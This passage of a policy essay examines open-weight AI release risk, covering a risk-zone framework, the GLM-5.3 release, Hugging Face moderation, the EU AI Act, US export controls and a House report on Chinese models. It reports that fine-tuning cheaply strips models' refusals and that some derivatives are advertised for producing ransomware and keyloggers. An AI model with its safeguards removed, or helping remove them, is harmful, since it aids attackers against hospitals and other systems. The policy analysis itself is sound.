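- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good network security or checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk a society can absorb. The model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than the society can absorb. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

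| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even for altered copies without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers an API while it considers releasing the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release |

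The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights because the developer can no longer check users or requests after release. A yellow model therefore becomes safe to publish only if its safeguards can survive tampering, society has become more resilient, or the first assessment was too pessimistic.

### One hypothetical model

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model with 100 billion weights. The version to be published would complete 5% of a set of attacks on real software. After the developer's team removes the model's refusals and fine-tunes it for hacking, it completes 20%. The best open-weight model already available completes 15%, and the best closed model completes 40%.

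The developer can measure enabling capability fairly well, and the relevant figure under the framework is 20%. The other factors are much less exact. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 50 gigabytes, so a skilled developer with one good machine could alter it and share the result with ordinary users. From this, the developer can tell who could misuse the model, but not how many people would. The developer can only describe the deployment environment, since nobody knows in advance where the copies will run.

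Suppose a survey measures resilience and finds that half of hospitals install security fixes within a month. The developer could not tell from this figure whether hospitals can cope with a model that succeeds at 20% of attacks.

Two careful reviewers could read the data correctly and still disagree. One might choose green because the model adds only five percentage points to what attackers can already download and gives small security teams a useful tool. The other might choose yellow because half of hospitals would still be exposed a month after a fix. They would differ on how much harm is acceptable and how to weigh a benefit to one group against a risk to another.

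Tse and colleagues intend this, and recommend "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor. One argument for this approach is that the factors affect each other. For example, most criminals could not run a dangerous model that needs a data centre, but a rigid limit on capability would not account for that.

But the framework also leaves out numbers that would narrow the disagreement. It calls for lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones but doesn't specify how much lower. If a closed model needed extra safeguards at 30% on this test, the limit for an open one might be 25% or 10%. The hypothetical model would be below the first limit but above the second.

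Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the "receiving society". An open release reaches every society at once, including the least resilient. A developer that judges risk by conditions in its own country could therefore approve a model that endangers hospitals elsewhere, but if it used the most vulnerable country as its standard, it might never release a capable model.

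### A company judging its own release

The framework, three of whose eight contributors work for Z.ai, presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice. According to the framework, Z.ai published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations. The source it cites is a statement Z.ai issued on 14 August, two weeks before it released the weights, so the statement could describe only the company's plans.

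Wagner, who praised the delay in comments to Reuters, may well be right, but he works for the framework's other publisher and gave feedback on the text, so his opinion is not an outside endorsement.

The framework also calls for worst-case testing like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but it has not publicly shown that it did. Its model card gives results on 16 benchmarks, three of them for cybersecurity, and includes no results for a version fine-tuned for harm.

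The framework also does not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone. A staged release suggests the yellow zone, but Z.ai published the weights after two weeks, and a full release belongs to the green zone. Since the safeguards are easy to remove, that decision fits the framework only if Z.ai considered the risk acceptable without them. Outsiders could challenge any such judgment if Z.ai published its reasons.

### What defenders gain from a delay

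The main argument for holding back weights is that it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best example. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models. That figure is for vulnerabilities found, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

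Two weeks gives defenders very little time to prepare. AISI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A two-week delay adds 7% to 12% to that lag. It might be enough time to warn the maintainers of a few hundred projects, but not for hospitals and small companies to update their systems.

Some people doubt that the danger justifies even that. The Batch points out that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. That was a fair reason for doubt in August, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 made it out of date within weeks. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is weak evidence of safety, because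 investigators rarely learn which model an attacker ran privately, but it counts against the most alarming forecasts for the first weeks.

### Rivals and insiders

A developer that delays a release loses users and does little to protect anyone if another company releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one developer could freely publish the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release.

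In August 2026 this objection was only partly true. Kimi K3 was already available, but its ExploitBench score was 32.2%, well below GLM-5.3's. The next open-weight model that clearly matched a strong closed one at hacking was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's. Z.ai might therefore have given defenders up to ten more weeks by withholding its model. That is a worthwhile gain, but withholding the model would have hurt Z.ai's business considerably, and the length of the delay would have depended on when a competitor released its weights.

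The other objection is that someone has to choose who gets early access. Z.ai itself made this complaint about Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that it argued open-source developers and small security teams should have access to defensive tools without a few closed-model companies controlling them. Yet the testing partners named for GLM-5.3 were established Chinese institutions. A maintainer in Brazil whose software contained one of the 2,436 flaws had to rely on Z.ai or a partner to report it.

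Z.ai tried to include more defenders through a programme called Open Source Shield, which audits selected projects and gives their maintainers access to a model for defensive work. It also restricted access for only two weeks, whereas The Batch describes the vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic as permanent. The short restriction limits how long outsiders are at a disadvantage, but it also gives early users little time to make repairs before attackers get the same tool.

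### Hugging Face's rule on hacking models

Once altered copies of a model appear, only the hosting site can remove them from public view. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model altered only to remove its safety training does not clearly break this rule, because the person who altered it may not have intended an attack.

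In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. The maker's page still offered an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro and another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. Several other accounts still offered models advertised for attacks. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

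An uploader can easily evade a rule based on purpose by deleting the word "offensive" from the description and publishing the same weights again. The obvious alternative, banning every model whose refusals have been removed, would take down thousands of pages, including those for tools that security testers and researchers use legally. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular program for removing refusals, argues that a model without refusals is just "an answering machine".

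A site could instead run a fixed set of malware requests on every altered copy of a highly capable model and restrict access to the copies that produce working malware. This would treat identical weights alike however they are described, and small models that cannot write a useful attack would stay available. Testing would cost more than reading descriptions, and uploaders might dispute the results, but probably only a few dozen base models are capable enough to need it.

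Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could make the site's moderation looser or stricter. Nvidia sells the chips on which most people run large models and publishes open models of its own, so it benefits when downloads are plentiful. But it can also afford a much larger moderation team, and it has more to lose from a scandal. Hacking models are one likely source of scandal, and tools for making fake nude images are another. In June, Transformer, the publication Stokel-Walker writes for, reported that the site hosted tools for making such images of senior American political figures.

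### How far removal reaches

By early September, Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads and linked to 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Even allowing for repeat downloads, there were too many copies to recall. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version, so the operators of another site might not know which terms applied.

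Removing altered versions from hosting sites is somewhat more effective for GLM-5.3 than for small models because GLM-5.3 is so large. It has 753 billion weights and takes up about 377 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. A person can share a 5-gigabyte model with friends or put it on a cheap web server, but few people will store and distribute a file 75 times as large for free. If a large site removes an altered version of GLM-5.3 soon after it appears, there may be few other places to get it.

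Most people also cannot run such a model at home, so they depend on hosting companies, which can refuse to run altered copies. Tse and colleagues count these companies' checks on customers and how they use the model among the main controls left after a release. These checks restrict only people who cannot afford their own hardware, and they become less effective each time someone trains a smaller model to do the same job.

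## Laws and export controls on open-weight models

Developers choose whether to stage a release, and a hosting site's rules apply only on that site. A law can bind every developer in a government's jurisdiction, but people anywhere can download a model published in one country. The European Union has binding rules for developers of large models, whether open or closed. The United States has mostly not restricted open release, though its lawmakers are debating whether to keep Chinese models out of government work. China promotes open models but also wants to control their risks.

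### What the EU exempts open models from

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as one if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. This includes foreign companies that make their models available for download in the EU.

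The Act relaxes some of these duties for open models unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning their abilities match those of the most advanced models.

| Duty of the provider | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
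| A representative in the EU, for foreign companies | Exempt | Applies |
| A copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| A public summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the weights, the model's design and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer must not make money from that access. GLM-5.3's licence might not qualify, because it requires a security review from very large companies that want to offer the model as a service.

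The exemptions reduce developers' paperwork but do not loosen any safety duty, since closed models without systemic risk do not have to undergo safety testing either. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable.

Many of the models that people misuse are well below this threshold. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. Small models like this make up much of the supply of altered copies.

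### A European model with a trillion weights

In October 2026, the French company Mistral released Large 4, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, so size alone does not determine whether they cross the threshold. Suppose a European developer trains a model of this size on 20 trillion tokens, using 100 billion weights for each token. These figures are invented, not Mistral's. Training would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would cross the threshold and lose the exemptions.

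With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴ and the developer could keep them, though the model would probably be only slightly weaker. The threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough measure of danger.

The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, but the systemic-risk duties apply if the Commission disagrees. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

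Some of these duties suit closed models better. Protecting weights from theft has little purpose once the developer has published them, and the developer cannot see incidents on other people's machines. Testing before release is therefore the most useful duty for an open model. The Commission's summary requires "adversarial testing" but leaves unclear whether that includes testing versions fine-tuned for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

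Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Mistral has reportedly committed to the Code.

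### Who answers for a derivative

Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, describes this threshold as an "indicative criterion". A modifier who exceeds it has to document only the changes and the new training data.

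For the hypothetical European model, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so a modifier could do more than 6,000 times as much fine-tuning without becoming a provider. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it, so someone who does this and publishes the result would have no provider duties under the Act, though other laws might still apply.

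This rule protects the thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes, but it is based on the amount of retraining, regardless of the effect. It would therefore miss the case METR raised about gpt-oss, in which an honest company makes a model much better at biology, unless the company retrained it on an enormous scale.

If the original developer has not published how much computing it used, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a derivative of a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for other derivatives, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*.

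Responsibility can also move to a company that has not changed the weights. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes a developer that supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes use there. If another company builds the model into a product for Europe anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and may struggle to supply documents about training it did not carry out.

These interpretations come from Commission guidelines, which guide enforcement but are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

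### What the EU enforces in December 2026

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

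On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act seems to have gone roughly as far as questions from the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter asking EU leaders to back full enforcement, in which tests, fines and removal from the market could follow those questions. The letter also warns that the strictest duties rest on what developers report about themselves. Checking those reports will take time, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act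 enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Withdrawal is a much weaker penalty for an open model than for a closed one, because an order can remove official download pages but not existing copies. A fine may also have little effect on a foreign developer that earns nothing in Europe.

The EU has also amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting people without their consent. According to Gao, the ban starts on 2 December 2026. It could help against commercial "nudify" services, but when someone runs a model in private, it faces the same difficulty as Britain's offence on image generators.

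### How American policy changed

American policy has favoured open release for most of the past two years. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them yet. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on advanced AI, which included reporting requirements for developers. His administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged companies to release open models.

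Some state rules apply to open and closed models alike. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework. It also requires reports of serious safety incidents. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model like the hypothetical European one would fall below it.

The federal government has a voluntary framework, dated 31 July 2026, for reviewing models before release. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) links to a report that the government refused, in a public records lawsuit, to release the seven-page document. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how the framework treats open weights.

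By the autumn, the debate had shifted from open models in general to Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions.

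The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models in mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Lawmakers had proposed two narrower bans. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would have the Department of Defense ban models linked to ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

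The defence bill also covers derivatives, including models that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged and models trained on a restricted model's answers. There is a security reason to include the last group, since CrowdStrike found some of DeepSeek-R1's biases in a Llama model trained on R1's answers. But such a ban is hard to enforce when nobody discloses a model's origins.

### What export controls can reach

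Export controls require a licence before someone sends a listed item abroad or shares it with a foreigner. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Before a model's weights are published, only a few organisations have them, so a government can forbid those organisations to send copies abroad and can restrict which employees have access. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, according to Harvard Law Review.

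A licence requirement does almost nothing once a model is published, because anyone can copy the file without asking the developer. American export rules have also long excluded much published information and software. A government can still restrict the advanced chips that the largest models need. Chip restrictions could make it harder for a foreign group to run Kimi K3, but they would hardly affect a compressed 15-gigabyte model that runs on a consumer graphics card.

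In January 2025 the Commerce Department proposed the only American rule written specifically for model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not control open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, objects that such an exclusion leaves most open-source development outside the controls. Oddly, the rule would also have been strictest for developers who kept control of their weights. The department later announced that it would not enforce the rule.

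On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department could not have ended access to an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 this way, because its users can run their own copies.

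The government lifted the controls on Anthropic nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. GLM-5.2 only partly supports this, since it still trailed the best closed models in hacking. The legal basis for the controls was also uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review, letting someone use a hosted model probably does not count as releasing the technology behind it, because the user never receives the weights.

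To stop an American company from publishing a model, the US government would have to act before the release, perhaps by requiring a licence to publish. That could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway.

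### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the most detailed official case so far for restricting Chinese models. They warn of a repeat of the Huawei affair, in which American carriers bought the Chinese company's network equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

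The committees examined three American companies. Bot Mutiny's summary shows how much they already use Chinese models:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure. One assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.
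- DoorDash had approved 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on running each of them.

Chinese models also accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading hosting site over the previous year. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, but together with the company evidence they make it very likely that American businesses use these models widely.

The evidence for lasting dependence is weaker. DoorDash said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it if the developer raises prices or disappears. The committees' argument is stronger for future versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so companies that expect free upgrades may eventually have to pay.

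On security, the report cites the finding that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects. It also says that GLM-5.3's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after researchers spent an estimated $4,400 removing its safeguards. Vonk gave a lower cost of $1,200, but either sum is small for an organised group. The committees also describe an attacker who broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in the autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

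Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees made twelve recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover the government's own systems, with a narrow process for waivers. Other proposals include an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models, a standard for recording where models come from, and a bill of materials for AI.

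The proposed ban could protect an agency from insecure code, backdoors, and having to replace a model in a hurry. It would not stop someone from using GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek to attack that agency, which is the danger behind some of the report's most alarming examples. Senator Tom Cotton cited possible backdoors when he called for a similar ban, and argued that audits provide only limited assurance, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Current detection methods are limited in this way, but the limitation applies to models from any country.

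The recommendation to record where models come from may be more useful. Without such records, an agency could buy a product like Composer 2 and not know that it contained a Chinese model. The records would also help the agency enforce a ban, or find affected systems after someone discovers a flaw in a model from any country.

### China's support for openness and control

At an AI conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source. He also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, so Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against reading his support for open source as approval of open release regardless of risk. Webster argues that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

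China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on the dangers of advanced models. The national committee on cybersecurity standards has since issued guidance recognising that flaws in a base model can spread to its derivatives, a problem specific to open release. Such guidance can influence developers but has less force than a law.

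In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. It is too early to know what the new rules will require of open releases. A requirement to test models before publication could matter a great deal outside China, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The House report says Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

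### Whom each kind of rule binds

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Developers in the country that requires it | Foreign developers and models already published |
| Export control | Companies that hold unpublished weights or sell advanced chips | Published weights and misuse at home |
| Liability for harm | People and companies that a court can identify and make pay | Anonymous uploaders and harm that nobody can trace to a model |
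| Duties for hosts | Hosting sites and companies that run models for others | Private copies and hosts in other countries |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else, including attackers |

Of these rules, only licensing could stop a dangerous model from becoming public. But it requires the government to judge a model's danger in advance, which OpenAI found difficult even with full access to its own model. Regulators might block useful models out of caution, or hurry and approve a model whose abilities become clear only after others improve it.

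Liability leaves the developer to decide whether to release a model, but may make them more careful because a mistake could be expensive. However, a victim would have to show which model the attacker used and that its release made a difference. Most reports of AI-assisted attacks do not name the model, and an attacker with several models could often have carried out the attack without any particular one of them.

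Duties for hosts have the advantage that hosting sites and cloud companies are few and easy to find. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms giving access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. This is most convincing for very large models, which few people can run themselves. However, some duties could also deprive defenders of useful models. Making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, an idea Lawfare mentions, could push them to drop those models altogether. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to analyse its own break-in.

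A procurement ban is easier to enforce than the other rules because the government can refuse to pay. It may also affect companies it doesn't bind, since a software firm with both government and private customers might prefer to maintain one version without Chinese models. Zhou expects such a chilling effect.

### The case against restriction

The best argument against restriction is that attackers can get open-weight models from other countries. In the House committees' own evidence, the highest-ranked American open-weight model ranks tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, attackers would lose little, because they could download stronger models from China. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that shutting down American open development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities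 and start-ups cannot afford to train a leading model, so they will build on whatever is available.

Banning the Chinese models would not solve this problem either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that the government could restrict procurement but a complete ban is impossible.

Restrictions could also harm competition. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that open models let small companies adapt AI to specialised uses. If only approved developers could publish weights, those companies would have to rely more on a few closed providers, who could raise prices or withdraw a model. Anthropic's customers had no warning when Fable 5 went offline in June, whereas a company with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it.

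Restricting access to weights would also hurt researchers who need them. A licensing system could give approved researchers access, but it would probably favour established institutions, and outsiders could no longer check a developer's claims without permission. Just Security similarly objects that export controls on open models would require developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

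These arguments are strong against a general ban, but each has limits. The argument from foreign supply works well against restricting an American model that trails several Chinese ones, but poorly against restricting one that would be the most dangerous open release in the world. The case of GLM-5.3 suggests that delaying a leading model can give defenders time even if rivals later catch up. The foreign supply argument would also be much weaker if China began to restrict its own releases.

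The objections are also weaker against duties that leave the weights public. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models to give users an alternative to the Chinese ones. That could help companies looking for a trustworthy model, but attackers would have no reason to choose the safer one.

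Requiring developers to test models for worst-case misuse before release, and to publish the results, would preserve most of the benefits of openness. The tests would cost developers money and take perhaps a few weeks, and small developers might need an exemption like the EU's. Companies in other countries could still skip the tests, but governments and customers could at least see which developers had done them.
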